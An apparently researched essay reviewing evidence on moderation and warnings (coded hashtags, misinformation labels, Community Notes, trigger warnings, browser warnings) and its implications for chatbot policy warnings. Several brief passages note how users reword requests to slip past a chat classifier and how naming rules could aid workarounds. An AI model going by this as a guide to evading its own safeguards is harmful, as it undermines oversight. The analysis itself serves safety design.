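Some people respond to a rule by disguising what they post. When Instagram restricted tags that promoted eating disorders, users changed the spelling, for example from "proana" (short for pro-anorexia) to "proanaa". Chancellor and colleagues studied these tags and found that posts under the altered spellings mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the wider eating disorder community (Georgia Tech, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help*, 2016).

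The evidence does not establish the claim, also in the university's headline, that the ban made things worse. Instagram restricted the tags for everyone, so there was no similar community with unrestricted tags for comparison. The people most committed to the subject were probably also the most likely to learn the new spellings, so posts under those spellings would look more extreme even if nobody's behaviour had changed.

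Flow's *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) reports that some users went beyond changing spellings and gave up hashtags and other written clues altogether. This leaves a text filter with very little to detect, but it also makes the posts harder for newcomers to find, which may reduce the harm even when the posts evade the filter.

Chancellor's team suggested leaving the tags searchable and showing links to help organisations, much as Google does with its box. But lighter moderation also has risks. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) compared discussions of eating disorders on Twitter, Reddit and TikTok. People sought support in similar ways on all three, but Twitter, where moderation was weaker, had more closed groups that amplified pro-anorexia messages. The platforms differ in many other ways, so moderation may not fully explain this difference.

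On TikTok, coded language has spread well beyond people with harmful aims. Users write "unalive" for "kill" or "suicide" because they expect the platform to limit videos that contain the ordinary words. Platforms often make posts less visible without telling the user, which probably encourages coded language. Grüning and Katsaros note that users have developed theories about "shadowbanning" as a result. If a video gets few views, its maker can't tell whether a word was to blame or people just weren't interested. Avoiding every suspicious word is a sensible precaution, even for someone who wants to talk about preventing suicide.

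People can evade a platform's rules without receiving a notice, as they did on Instagram. They can also do so where the platform enforces nothing. Users who saw Twitter's prompt could still send their reply unchanged, but about 4% of the replies that triggered it ended up with a disguised swearword. Some of those users were probably just being a little more polite, as newspapers are when they print asterisks.

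Enforcement therefore looks like the main cause of deliberate evasion, because people gain little by disguising a post that nobody will block. Vague rules probably lead more people with nothing to hide to disguise their posts too. A notice may mostly affect how quickly users discover which wording gets through. But none of these studies varied enforcement, vagueness and notices separately. To do so, a platform could remove the same posts for everyone and randomly vary whether users received no notice, a general one, or one that named the rule. Human reviewers would have to judge the later posts, because they can recognise disguised words.

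### An audience and a private chat

When a Twitter user takes the insult out of a reply after a warning, the offence is gone and the warning has served its purpose. But someone who rewords a request for malware usually still wants the malware and may be trying to get around the warning, so a high rate of revision after a chatbot's warning would not be a good sign in itself. The exception is the user who had a legitimate purpose all along and has now explained it.

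Anger also plays a larger part in public arguments. Twitter designed its prompt for people in what psychologists call a "hot state", who might regret their reply an hour later. Few people ask for help with a cyberattack in a moment of anger. A pause might work better when someone asks a chatbot to write a cruel message to a former partner, because that is much more like an angry tweet.

Public moderation can also influence people who did nothing wrong. In Facebook discussions with 20 or fewer comments, deleting one comment led the other participants to write about 0.9 fewer comments that Facebook later hid or deleted. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2023) studied 85.5 million posts in two Reddit forums to see whether removal explanations also affect people who only witness them. Nobody else sees a warning in a private chat, so a chat company can't expect this benefit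 and has to reach each user separately.

A warning could have more effect in a private chat than on a public platform. Yildirim and colleagues thought that Twitter users might have been less surprised by a stranger's warning because they knew their tweets were public. Many people treat a chatbot more like a diary, and a warning may be their first sign that a company checks what they type. Learning this could deter misuse more than any particular wording would. It could also discourage people from asking about embarrassing subjects that the rules allow, and a count of repeat violations would not measure that effect.

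## Labels on false or disputed posts

Twitter's prompt and Facebook's removal notices went to the people who wrote the posts. Platforms also label false or disputed posts to influence readers, who have broken no rule. These labels give readers information about someone else's claim, whereas a policy warning is about a user's own request, and users usually know more about their own aims than the company does. Research on labels is therefore a better guide to whether people notice and understand a warning than to whether they will give up something they want.

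The simplest label is a small tag from a fact-checker. After the 2016 American election, Facebook began adding the words "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" to stories that outside organisations had found false. Another kind of label fills the screen until the reader chooses to go back or continue. On X, formerly Twitter, users propose short corrections, called Community Notes, and rate each other's. X shows a note under the post only if enough raters with opposing views find it helpful.

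### Readers who distrust fact-checkers

Labels generally reduce both belief in false posts and sharing of them, according to a review by Martel and Rand (2023), *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*. The size of the effect depends on the label's design and the post's topic. Some studies find no effect. Zhang, a journalism researcher at the University of Iowa, tested two kinds of Twitter label on misinformation about immigration, and neither directly affected how credible people found it or whether they intended to share it.

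Labels might not work on people who distrust fact-checkers. In the United States, Republicans are more likely to distrust them. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. Some participants saw true and false posts without labels, while others saw similar posts with labels on a high proportion of the false ones.

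| | All participants | Those who most distrusted fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in belief in false headlines | 27.6% | 12.9% |
| Fall in sharing of false headlines | 24.7% | 16.7% |

The first column includes the distrustful participants, so the gap between people who trust fact-checkers and people who don't must be wider than the table shows. Still, the labels worked to some extent on everyone.

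Distrust of fact-checkers reduced the labels' effect on belief by more than half, but their effect on sharing by only about a third. In a master's thesis containing an earlier version of the analysis, Martel (2023) found no evidence that trust changed the effect on sharing. The Psychologist reports two explanations from the researchers. People may believe a particular label while remaining sceptical of fact-checkers in general, or they may worry about their reputation if they share a labelled post. The second would explain why distrust reduced the effect on sharing less than the effect on belief. It would also suggest that warnings might work less well in chat products, because nobody else sees what a user asks a chatbot.

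It is less clear who should issue a label. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) describes the earlier evidence as mixed, and cites one experiment in which labels from fact-checkers deterred sharing more than labels from news media, the public or AI. A chat product's warnings come from the company and are usually triggered by a classifier. That seems like a weak source, but distrust may matter less for a threat than for a fact-check. A fact-checker has to persuade readers that a claim is false, while a chat company can close an account whether or not its owner agrees with the rules. Distrust would matter more for a warning meant to teach people the rules, because a user who thinks the classifier is usually wrong will learn little from it.

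### Labels people overlook

Labels can also fail because people don't see them. In *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (Kaiser, Wei and colleagues, 2020), 40 Princeton students looked up four facts on Google. In two of the searches, the researchers added a warning that one site contained disinformation. For half of the students, the warning was a line of bold text with a red icon beside the search result. The other half got a full red screen, adapted from Google's malware warning, when they clicked the result.

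Students went past the warning beside the result 33 times out of 40, and past the full-screen warning 18 times out of 40. In interviews afterwards, 13 of the 20 students shown the warning beside the result had not realised they had seen a disinformation warning. All 20 students shown the full-screen warning noticed it, but seven took it for a virus or another security threat and quickly went back without reading the text, so it changed what they did without informing them.

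Platforms were slow to adopt interrupting screens. Princeton CITP's *Warnings That Work* (2021) points out that the newer labels on Facebook and Twitter still had small icons and discreet placement, much like the labels Facebook had tried and discarded four years before. ChatGPT's orange boxes appeared with the user's prompt and resembled the label beside the search result more than an interrupting screen. ChatGPT's newer warning about CSAM interrupts the user, so people should at least notice it.

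Kaiser and colleagues tested eight full-screen warnings on 238 online workers, using a simulated search engine. Some warnings explained disinformation in black text on white. Others showed a skull or a policeman on a red background, with very few words. People looked at another source in 86% of searches with a warning and 19% of searches without one.

The warning's design made little difference. Among liberal participants, 87% went to another source after seeing the warning that people understood best, and 85% did so after seeing the one people understood worst, a skull with the words "This website is dangerous". The skull warning was also the most frightening, but 82% still went to another source after seeing the least frightening one. Results for conservatives were similar. Kaiser and colleagues suspect that most of the effect came from friction, because picking another search result was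 easier than reading a warning and deciding whether to believe it.

They did not test friction directly, and they acknowledge that the least informative warning was also the most frightening, so fear could have made up for what it failed to explain. A blank screen with a "continue" button would have helped separate these explanations. The samples were also small. Liberal participants saw the clearest warning only 39 times, so the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

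The experiment also made the warning easy to obey, because other results on the page contained the same fact. A user with no good alternative has more reason to click through. The researchers counted a visit to another source as a success, whereas a chat company would call it displacement if a user left for another chatbot to ask for malware.

A few students resented the interruption. One returned to the blocked site after realising that the warning was about disinformation, not malware, and told the researchers, "You can give me suggestions." Another ignored the warning after learning that Princeton University, not Google, had flagged the site. Users could object to policy warnings in the same way if they think a rule protects the company rather than them.

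### The implied truth effect

When a platform labels some false posts, readers may conclude that the unlabelled ones are true. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) explain why this is a reasonable mistake. A missing label may mean that nobody has checked the post, or that someone has checked it and found it accurate. Unless readers are certain that nobody checked, the missing label should make them slightly more confident that the post is true. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the inference "is actually perfectly rational".

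In the first of two experiments, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some people saw Facebook's "disputed" tag on six of the 12 false headlines. They rated the tagged headlines 0.187 on average and the untagged false ones 0.229. People who saw no tags rated the false headlines 0.220. Both differences from the no-tag group were small, perhaps because many people overlooked the tag.

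In the second experiment, researchers asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. Without any stamps, people would have considered sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When the researchers put a red "FALSE" stamp on three quarters of the false headlines, the figure fell to 16.1% for the stamped false headlines but rose to 36.2% for the unstamped ones.

These percentages can be used to estimate when labels do more harm than good. Suppose a platform carries 100 false posts and people respond to each as they did in the second experiment.

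| False posts with a label | Labelled posts people would share | Unlabelled posts people would share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 20 | 3 | 29 | 32 |
| 32 | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| 60 | 10 | 14 | 24 |

With 20 labels, people would share slightly more false posts than with none. The labels start to help once they cover about a third of the false posts, which is also the threshold Pennycook and colleagues give. The accuracy ratings from the first experiment imply a threshold closer to a fifth.

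In practice the threshold is probably lower still, because the table assumes that an unlabelled post gains as much credibility when labels are rare as when they are common. Participants in the second experiment had read that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines. Someone who sees one label a month has much less reason to think the unlabelled posts have passed a check.

The effect extends beyond news headlines. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) tested labels on AI-generated images and found that people who saw them were more likely to believe misleading claims illustrated with unlabelled, human-made images. They were also less likely to believe true claims illustrated with labelled AI images. People treated the labels as evidence about the claim, although the labels indicated only that AI had generated the image.

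An unflagged request to a chatbot could seem approved in the same way, though no one appears to have tested this. Users would have more reason to infer approval in a chat product than on Facebook, because software scans the messages, whereas fact-checkers can examine only a small share of posts. Suppose a user thinks there is a 40% chance that a request breaks the rules, then sends it and gets no warning. If the classifier catches 80% of violations and never flags permitted requests, the chance drops to about 12%. If it catches only 20%, the chance drops to about 35%. Users don't know how good the classifier is, and if the model also gives a helpful answer, most will probably assume they did nothing wrong.

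The risk that users misread a missing warning may be greatest when a company stops warning about some topics but not others, as OpenAI did in February 2025. People who remember the orange warning boxes could assume that a topic without one is now allowed.

When Pennycook and colleagues also stamped three quarters of the true headlines "TRUE", people said they would consider sharing only 26.9% of the unstamped false ones, slightly fewer than with no stamps at all. The equivalent in a chat product would be a notice that a request is allowed, but this would be very useful to anyone testing which wordings get past the classifier.

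A company could instead tell users that a missing warning doesn't mean approval. The experiment suggests this would only partly work. The researchers had told people that some headlines without a "FALSE" stamp had not been checked, but 38% still thought fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines. Adding the "TRUE" stamps reduced that share to 16%.

### Community Notes and the cost of delay

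Labels on X give the best evidence of what people do outside an experiment. In X's own randomised test, people who saw a note were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the post. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, studied 6,757 posts that received notes in the spring of 2023. They built a comparison for each from posts that had spread similarly and had a proposed note that X never showed. After the note appeared, a post gained 46% fewer reposts and 44% fewer likes than its comparison, but only 13.5% fewer views.

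Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*. In a difference-in-differences study of 237,180 posts, they estimated that notes reduced later reposting by 61%.

Both estimates exceed the effect in X's test partly because posts spread in chains. If everyone becomes 30% less likely to repost something, the first round of reposts falls by 30% and the second by 51%, because fewer people see the post and a smaller share of them repost it. Slaughter and colleagues found that notes shortened these chains. A private request to a chatbot doesn't spread, so a policy warning's effect can't compound this way, and the figures from X's test are the fairer comparison.

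Notes do much less when they come late.

| Time between post and note | Fall in reposts after the note | Fall in all reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 50% | 25% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 44% | 12% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 39% | 4% |
| More than 47 hours | 6% | 0.1% |

Across all posts, notes prevented about 12% of reposts. The slowest notes may have revived interest in old posts, which gained 14% more views than expected after the note appeared. A note can't undo earlier reposts, but posts that receive a quick note probably differ from the rest in other ways, so speed may not explain the whole pattern.

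Delay may also explain some conflicting results. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) points out that the same team reported a 61% reduction in one analysis and no effect on engagement with misinformation in another. Notes could work well on the posts that have them and still make little difference to misinformation overall.

Most proposed notes never appear. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health posts. The first note took a median of 10.4 hours to arrive, and raters took another 7.2 hours to reach a verdict. Raters never reached a verdict on 88% of the notes. In a later study of health posts, *Better with Experience* (2026), only 10% of notes earned a "helpful" rating.

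Notes on divisive subjects are even less likely to appear, because X requires agreement between people who usually disagree. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that X never showed 74% of the accurate notes about the 2024 American presidential election.

A chat company can avoid the delay, since its classifier scores a request within moments. But the company then has to act on a score that may be wrong, without the agreement among people that X waits for. It could block a dangerous answer at once and wait for a human reviewer before sending a warning about the account.

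Explaining the reason for a warning may also help. Mohammadi and colleagues report that users generally prefer notes to labels that only mark a post as false, because notes give context. Slaughter and colleagues found that notes in simple language were associated with larger drops in reposting. Neither finding contradicts the experiment in which wording hardly mattered, because a note doesn't interrupt users. They can scroll past it, so its effect depends on its content.

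### Authors who delete their posts

The post's author is more like a warned chat user than anyone else a note affects, because the note criticises something the author did. Notes made authors 94% more likely to delete the post, according to *Community-Based Fact-Checking Reduces the Spread of Misleading Posts on Social Media*, the University of Giessen's summary of the study by Chuai and colleagues.

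*Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?* compared posts whose notes scored just high enough to appear with posts whose notes fell just short. Deletions were an estimated 32% higher when the note appeared. This result applies to borderline notes, which may embarrass post authors less than clear-cut ones, so the two estimates don't necessarily conflict.

Public embarrassment seems to be a large part of the effect, and that pressure is missing in a private chat. The University of Rochester reports that verified users were especially quick to delete posts after a public note, and attributes this to concern for their credibility.

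Notes also have drawbacks. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research in which displaying a note increased anger in the replies by 13% and moral outrage by 16%. Other studies in their review found that users whose posts received notes posted less often afterwards, which resembles the temporary drop in commenting after Facebook deleted a comment. A platform should therefore check whether these users have become more careful or are only posting less.

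### Meta's decision to drop fact-checkers

On 7 January 2025, a month before OpenAI removed its orange boxes, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and have users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads write notes instead. According to *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025), the new system is based on Community Notes and uses the same open-source algorithm, so it is likely to have the same trouble with divisive subjects.

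Facebook had removed labels before. Kaiser and colleagues report that it dropped the original "disputed" tag after internal studies found it of limited use. The 2025 decision went further by ending the fact-checking as well as the labels.

*Fact-Checking and Misinformation* found that fact-checking by Agence France-Presse (AFP), a news agency that did this work for Facebook, reduced the circulation of misinformation. Working with AFP, researchers recorded the stories that its fact-checkers proposed at daily meetings between December 2021 and June 2023, and compared those AFP checked with similar ones it did not. Ending the programme in the United States has therefore probably allowed some false stories to spread further, unless users' notes have limited their spread as much as fact-checking did.

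No published study appears to have measured whether they have. Meta could have compared the United States with countries that still had fact-checkers, but it changed other moderation policies at the same time, so the comparison would measure the combined effect of these changes.

If a random group of American users had kept the fact-checkers' labels, the labels' effect could have been separated from that of the other changes. Even then, the groups would have influenced each other, because someone who sees a label and decides not to share a story also keeps it from friends in the other group. A chat company doesn't have this problem, because removing one user's warnings has little effect on what anyone else sees.

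## Warnings before distressing content

A trigger warning tells people that something they are about to read or watch may upset them. The term comes from trauma research, where a trigger is a reminder of a traumatic event that can bring back unwanted memories of it. *Typology of content warnings and trigger warnings* explains that some researchers use the term only for warnings aimed at trauma survivors, while others use it interchangeably with "content warning".

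Instagram's version is the sensitivity screen, which blurs a photo and places a short notice over it. The user can tap to see the photo or scroll past. When Instagram introduced the screens, users reported photos and a review team decided which ones to cover, according to Hunter-Hart's *Instagram's 'Sensitive Content' Filters Are Trigger Warnings*. Both kinds of warning are meant to let people prepare themselves or turn away.

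### Twelve studies of trigger warnings

*A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) pooled 12 studies with more than 7,000 participants. Most of the studies randomly assigned people to receive either a warning or no warning before distressing material. The effect sizes below come from Life in Mind's summary of an early version of the analysis, which has the same title. The numbers of studies come from the Association for Psychological Science's *Caution*.

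| Outcome | Studies | Average effect | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress after seeing the material | 9 | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
| Anxiety before seeing it | 5 | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
| Avoidance | 5 | 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.21 |
| Comprehension | 3 | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |

The effect is the difference between the average scores of warned and unwarned people, divided by the typical spread of scores. An effect of 0.43 means that about two thirds of warned people were more anxious than the average unwarned person. With an effect of 0.02, the share is 51%, close to the 50% expected if warnings did nothing. So warnings made people more anxious beforehand without making the material easier to bear.

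The studies' results seem to have been consistent for distress but not for anxiety. If five studies of average size had all measured the same effect, the margin of error would have been roughly 0.07 either way. The actual margin was 0.34, so the true average could be anything from a trivial rise in anxiety to a large one. The type of warning probably doesn't explain the inconsistency. In Heterodox Academy's *The Illusion of 'Following the Science' in the War Over Trigger Warnings*, Bridgland and colleagues report similar results for vague and specific warnings.

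The British Psychological Society's *Do trigger warnings work as intended?* describes mixed findings on whether warnings lead people to avoid distressing content. Warnings either made no difference or, in some circumstances, made people more likely to look at it. In one study it cites, people choosing between articles more often picked those with a warning.

Nearly all the results came from samples that included trauma survivors, so the warnings didn't fail just because the researchers tested only people without trauma. But most studies lasted a single session and most participants were Western adults, so the pooled results are weak evidence about teenagers or people who see such warnings every day for years.

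### Who uncovers a blurred image

In *Curiosity Disturbed the Cat*, Bridgland, Bellet and Takarangi tested whether Instagram's screens help people avoid upsetting images. In the first of two studies, about 80% of participants said they would uncover a blurred photo. In the second, about 85% uncovered one when given the choice.

The screens are supposed to help vulnerable people in particular, but the evidence suggests that vulnerable people look about as often as everyone else. In *To look or not to look*, Simister, Bridgland and Takarangi (2024) showed people a series of screens, and people uncovered them at similar rates whatever their vulnerabilities. This differs from the first study, in which people with more symptoms of depression or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) were keener to uncover the image, according to Flinders University's *Warning screens fail to deter Instagram users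 from seeing graphic content* (2023).

In *A nervous wait* (2023), 263 people spent five minutes clicking through an imitation Instagram feed in which about a third of the images were unpleasant and blurred. On average they uncovered 71% of the blurred images, and just over half of the participants uncovered all of them. The researchers had already excluded 34 people who said they uncovered images because they thought the task required it, but others may have felt the same pressure without saying so.

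Participants left 29% of the unpleasant images covered, although these numbers are usually taken as a failure. Without screens, all of those images would have been visible. This doesn't contradict the meta-analysis, which compared people with and without warnings. A blur hides the picture until someone uncovers it, regardless of the wording of the notice, so it may reduce exposure even if the wording has no effect.

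A second study in the same paper tested whether the screens cause anxiety. The 203 participants saw either Instagram's screens or plain grey squares, and could not uncover either. Anxiety rose only among those who saw the screens. The difference remained when the researchers compared only people who believed something unpleasant lay underneath.

In a third study, 220 people had to look at the unpleasant images, and half of them saw a warning screen first. Anxiety rose by about the same amount in both groups. Because nobody could avoid the images, the study tested only whether a warning screen helps people prepare, and it found no sign that it does.

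### Forbidden fruit or missing information

Researchers often explain these results by the forbidden fruit hypothesis, which holds that restricting something makes people want it more. It resembles reactance, but the main feeling is curiosity rather than annoyance. *Is forewarned forearmed?*, a Flinders University thesis, reports preliminary support for the hypothesis, in that people seemed more eager to view distressing material with a trigger warning than with a neutral message.

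The hypothesis that warnings make people more likely to look has not held up well as a general rule. On average, warned people don't look more often than unwarned people. Many people do uncover content hidden behind a warning, but this isn't evidence for the hypothesis, because people also look at a great deal of unpleasant material that has no warning. Even the result from the study of articles could have another explanation, since a warning makes one headline stand out from the rest.

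A better explanation is that people want to know what they are missing. In *Beyond the blur*, Simister (2024) varied how much the warning screens revealed about the picture. People uncovered the picture most often when it was behind Instagram's usual screen, which doesn't describe it, and least often when the screen included a description. Both kinds of screen restricted the picture equally, so restriction alone can't explain the difference.

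A large survey supports the same conclusion, though less clearly than its headline figures suggest. In *Experiences of Social Media Platforms' Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, Marchant, Lewis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,294 people, 95% of whom had a history of self-harm. About 64% said they would be "very likely" to click on a post with a generic warning, compared with 15% for a post whose warning specifically mentioned self-harm. But almost 40% said a specific warning would make them more likely to look, and only about a third said less likely. The 64% and 15% figures may come from questions that used different scales, in which case the difference between them means little.

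More than three quarters of the respondents with a history of self-harm said they had harmed themselves more severely as a result of seeing such content online. A specific warning could help many of them avoid it, but it could also lead others to it.

A short description of a covered image does not seem to upset people. In *Adding brief content-related information to sensitive-content screens* (2024), brief descriptions caused no more anxiety than ordinary screens, while detailed ones caused more. Descriptions made people less likely to uncover the image, but most still did.

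*How to Design a Trigger Warning* (Willems, Glombiewski and colleagues, 2026) concludes that warnings are most beneficial when they specify both the content and the feelings it may cause. An experiment by the same team only partly supports this, because it suggests that vague warnings can do harm but not that detailed ones help. In the experiment, 143 adults watched a violent film after a detailed warning, a vague one or only an age restriction (Setionago, 2026, *How the wording of a trigger warning changes our psychological response*). Over the next three days, people who had read the vague warning had more intrusive memories of the film than those who had read the detailed one. People who had seen only the age restriction had no such increase, and neither warning reduced anxiety.

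Telling people how to cope has worked better. In *Including cognitive emotion regulation instructions on sensitive-content screens reduces distress* (2025), people reported less distress when the screen told them to distract themselves or think about the image differently. They rated their distress soon after reading the instruction, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

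### A week on social media

Until 2025, nearly all of this evidence came from experiments in which people knew researchers were watching. Bridgland, Moeck and Takarangi then asked 261 people aged 17 to 25 to keep a diary for a week. Nearly half saw trigger warnings, about four each. Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025) reports that nearly 90% of those who saw a warning chose to view the content, mostly out of curiosity. People with more symptoms of PTSD, anxiety or depression were no more likely to avoid it.

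The 90% seems to include everyone who looked at least once. In *Trigger warnings spark curiosity more than caution, new research indicates*, Dolan (2025) reports that about 11% always avoided the content and more than a third always looked. The remaining half or so looked at some posts and not others, although most people leaned towards looking. Some avoided particular subjects, such as cruelty to animals, or material that didn't suit their mood. These people used the warnings much as supporters of warnings intend.

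The diaries had no comparison group, so they can't show how often the same people would have looked at similar posts without a warning. They also relied on memory, and people may forget the warnings they scrolled past.

Meta's figures for nude images in Instagram's direct messages look more encouraging. Mediaweek, an Australian trade publication, reports that recipients left over 40% of blurred images unviewed in one month, and that in another month 45% of users warned about forwarding such an image decided not to. Many recipients may never have wanted the pictures, and some senders would have changed their minds anyway. The forwarding warning is the closest one here to a policy warning, because it concerns something the user is about to do. A randomised test of it would be more useful to a chat company than another study of blurred photos.

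### Choice and consent

People who defend trigger warnings can accept most of this evidence. They argue that people should be able to decide what they look at, and that giving a warning respects this whether or not it reduces distress. The Mental Elf's *Trigger warnings*, a commentary by three suicide prevention researchers, gives the example of some Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Australians, for whom seeing the name or image of someone who has died can violate a strongly held cultural prohibition. A warning that lets them avoid this has value even if most viewers feel no better, and a distress scale could easily miss that value.

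In a survey of 205 German students, Sevincer, Tenbrueggen and Sokolis (*Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, 2024) found that 83% favoured warnings before potentially upsetting material, although 60% expected a warning to make them feel worse beforehand. The students may value being able to choose whether to see the material. But almost half also believed that warnings would lead them to avoid it, so some of their support is based on an effect that the experiments have not found.

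The experiments could also miss a real benefit. *Understanding Safety in Online Mental Health Forums* argues that topic tags and warnings help people choose when to read a post as well as whether to read it. A single-session study can't detect the benefit to someone who heeds a warning and saves a painful post for a better day.

The consent argument is weaker if it depends on warnings making people feel respected. In *Sending Signals* (Pratt, Jones and colleagues, 2025), 738 American students watched a short lecture on trauma, and a trigger warning did not change how caring or trustworthy the instructor seemed. In the experiment with the violent film, people felt highly respected whether or not they had read a warning. But a warning can respect someone's choice even if they don't notice, so these results don't refute the stronger form of the argument.

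The consent argument for warnings requires that people know what they are agreeing to see. Instagram's "This photo may contain graphic or violent content" gives them very little information, and many will tap just to find out. People who defend warnings on grounds of consent therefore have reason to object to such vague wording.

Institutions may also treat a warning as enough. Teachers in *Applying Trauma‐Informed Principles to Support Learner Engagement and Wellbeing*, a study of British medical education, thought warnings built trust but could shift responsibility onto students. PsyPost's *Study finds trigger warnings may not benefit those they intend to help* describes a similar worry among researchers, that warnings become a "sticker-fix" and reduce efforts to find support that works.

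### A warning with no consequence

The weakest warnings researchers have tested leave the content one click away and attach no consequence to clicking. The decoy pornography sites were also one click away, but their warnings mentioned a crime or the harm involved, and many more people turned back. Full-screen disinformation warnings carried no penalty either, but people could easily get the same facts from another search result. A vague box beside a full answer in a chat product comes with neither a penalty nor an alternative, so it will probably stop few people.

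However, a trigger warning lets people choose whether to see the content, so tapping through it doesn't disregard the warning in the way that repeating a forbidden request disregards a policy warning. The share of people who uncovered a photo, 85%, therefore doesn't predict how many chat users will persist after a policy warning.

Curiosity would also work differently in chat, because users wrote the request themselves, whereas Instagram users don't know what is under the blur. Chat users may not know which rule they broke, though, and some will resend the message to find out. Naming the rule might prevent those attempts, but it would also help people looking for a workaround. The forbidden fruit hypothesis could also apply more to chat products than to Instagram, because chat products actually forbid things.

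The finding on anxiety may apply more directly to policy warnings, since a message about a user's own conduct gives them more to worry about than a message about a photo. About 90% of Marchant and colleagues' respondents who had posts removed by a platform for mental health or self-harm content said the removal was harmful to them at the time. Removing a post is harsher than sending a warning, but a company that sends policy warnings to people who write about self-harm should measure how those users feel afterwards as well as what they type.

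## Browser security warnings: repetition and false alarms

Web browsers warn people before they open a page that may be dangerous. Some warnings are nearly always right, others are usually wrong, and people may see the same one many times. Browsers therefore provide the best evidence on how repetition and false alarms weaken a warning.

### What people clicked through in 2013

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how Chrome and Firefox users responded to 25.4 million full-page warnings. Malware warnings appear when a site may infect the computer, and phishing warnings appear when a site may be a fake built to steal passwords. Certificate warnings appear when the browser can't confirm a site's identity, which could mean someone is intercepting the connection. The table shows the share of warnings that users clicked through to reach the page.

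| Warning | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 23.2% | 7.2% |
| Phishing | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| Certificate | 70.2% | 33.0% |

The malware and phishing warnings came from a Google list that was almost never wrong. Certificate warnings, by contrast, often appear when there is no attack. Wanner, in *Improving SSL Warnings*, a note on later research at Google, writes that real attacks cause a very small fraction of certificate errors and blames website owners for most of the rest. Felt, in slides also titled *Improving SSL warnings*, adds causes on the user's side, such as a wrong computer clock, antivirus software, and the login page of a public wifi network.

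People mostly obeyed the accurate warnings, and Chrome users mostly ignored the inaccurate ones. But accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because Firefox users obeyed two thirds of their certificate warnings, which were also inaccurate.

Part of the gap between the browsers' click-through rates arises because Firefox by default remembered a site that the user had accepted, while Chrome repeated the warning at every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who turns back from one flagged site but visits another nine times. That person clicks through 50% of the warnings in Firefox and 90% in Chrome, for the same behaviour. A chat company that counts ignored warnings per message instead of per user would get a similarly inflated figure.

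Repetition may also have made people careless. The most common certificate error in Chrome produced 56% of the warnings, and people clicked through 82% of those, about half of them within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates produced 18% of the warnings, and people clicked through 57% of those, taking a second longer. Akhawe and Felt interpret the difference as fatigue, though they also suggest that an expired certificate surprises people because the site used to work.

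Chrome's malware warning was accurate, but the share of users who ignored it still ranged from 11% to 25%, depending on the week. Chrome blocked a whole page if any part of it, such as an advert, came from a site on its malware list, so people sometimes saw the warning on a well-known site and may have trusted the site more than the warning.

### A redesign people obeyed without understanding

In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues tried to write a certificate warning that people would understand. They replaced the technical language with "Your connection is not private" and a sentence about attackers stealing passwords, messages or credit cards. They also used a bright blue button for turning back and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced".

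In an experiment on early versions of Chrome, people obeyed the old warning 30.9% of the time, the new text in the old design 32.1% of the time, and the new text and design together 58.3% of the time. After Google released the new warning to everyone, the rate rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty alone doesn't explain the rise.

The new text hardly improved understanding. In a separate survey, the researchers asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email, and offered two answers: a hacker might read the email, or the computer might get malware. Only 49% of people who read the new text chose the correct answer, that a hacker might read the email. That was more than the 38% for Chrome's old text, but about what guessing would produce.

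The researchers also could not tell which warnings marked real attacks. If most certificate errors are harmless, most of the extra people who turned back were leaving safe sites. Google accepted this because a real attack can be serious and the browser can't distinguish one from a harmless error. A chat company could use the same design tricks to make people obey an inaccurate policy warning, but it would mostly be stopping legitimate requests.

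Felt and colleagues also could not count the people who switched browsers because they never found the hidden link. Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings*, which describes a later redesign for Firefox, lists keeping such users as a business goal. Losing users to another product is evidently a practical concern even when that product is no more permissive.

### How quickly attention fades

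People can ignore a warning because they no longer notice it (habituation) or because they no longer believe it. Habituation begins early. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned the brains of people looking at security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and dropped further after that.

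*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed 15 people through five daily scans and tracked their eye movements. Each person saw 40 different warnings four times a day, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the rest changed each time they appeared, with a symbol, a red background, or an animation that made the warning shake or grow.

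People's eyes rested on about 0.25 fewer points on a warning with each repetition, or roughly 0.75 fewer over a day's four showings. The number recovered by about 0.37 overnight, around half of the day's loss. It fell more slowly when the warnings changed, but didn't recover any faster overnight.

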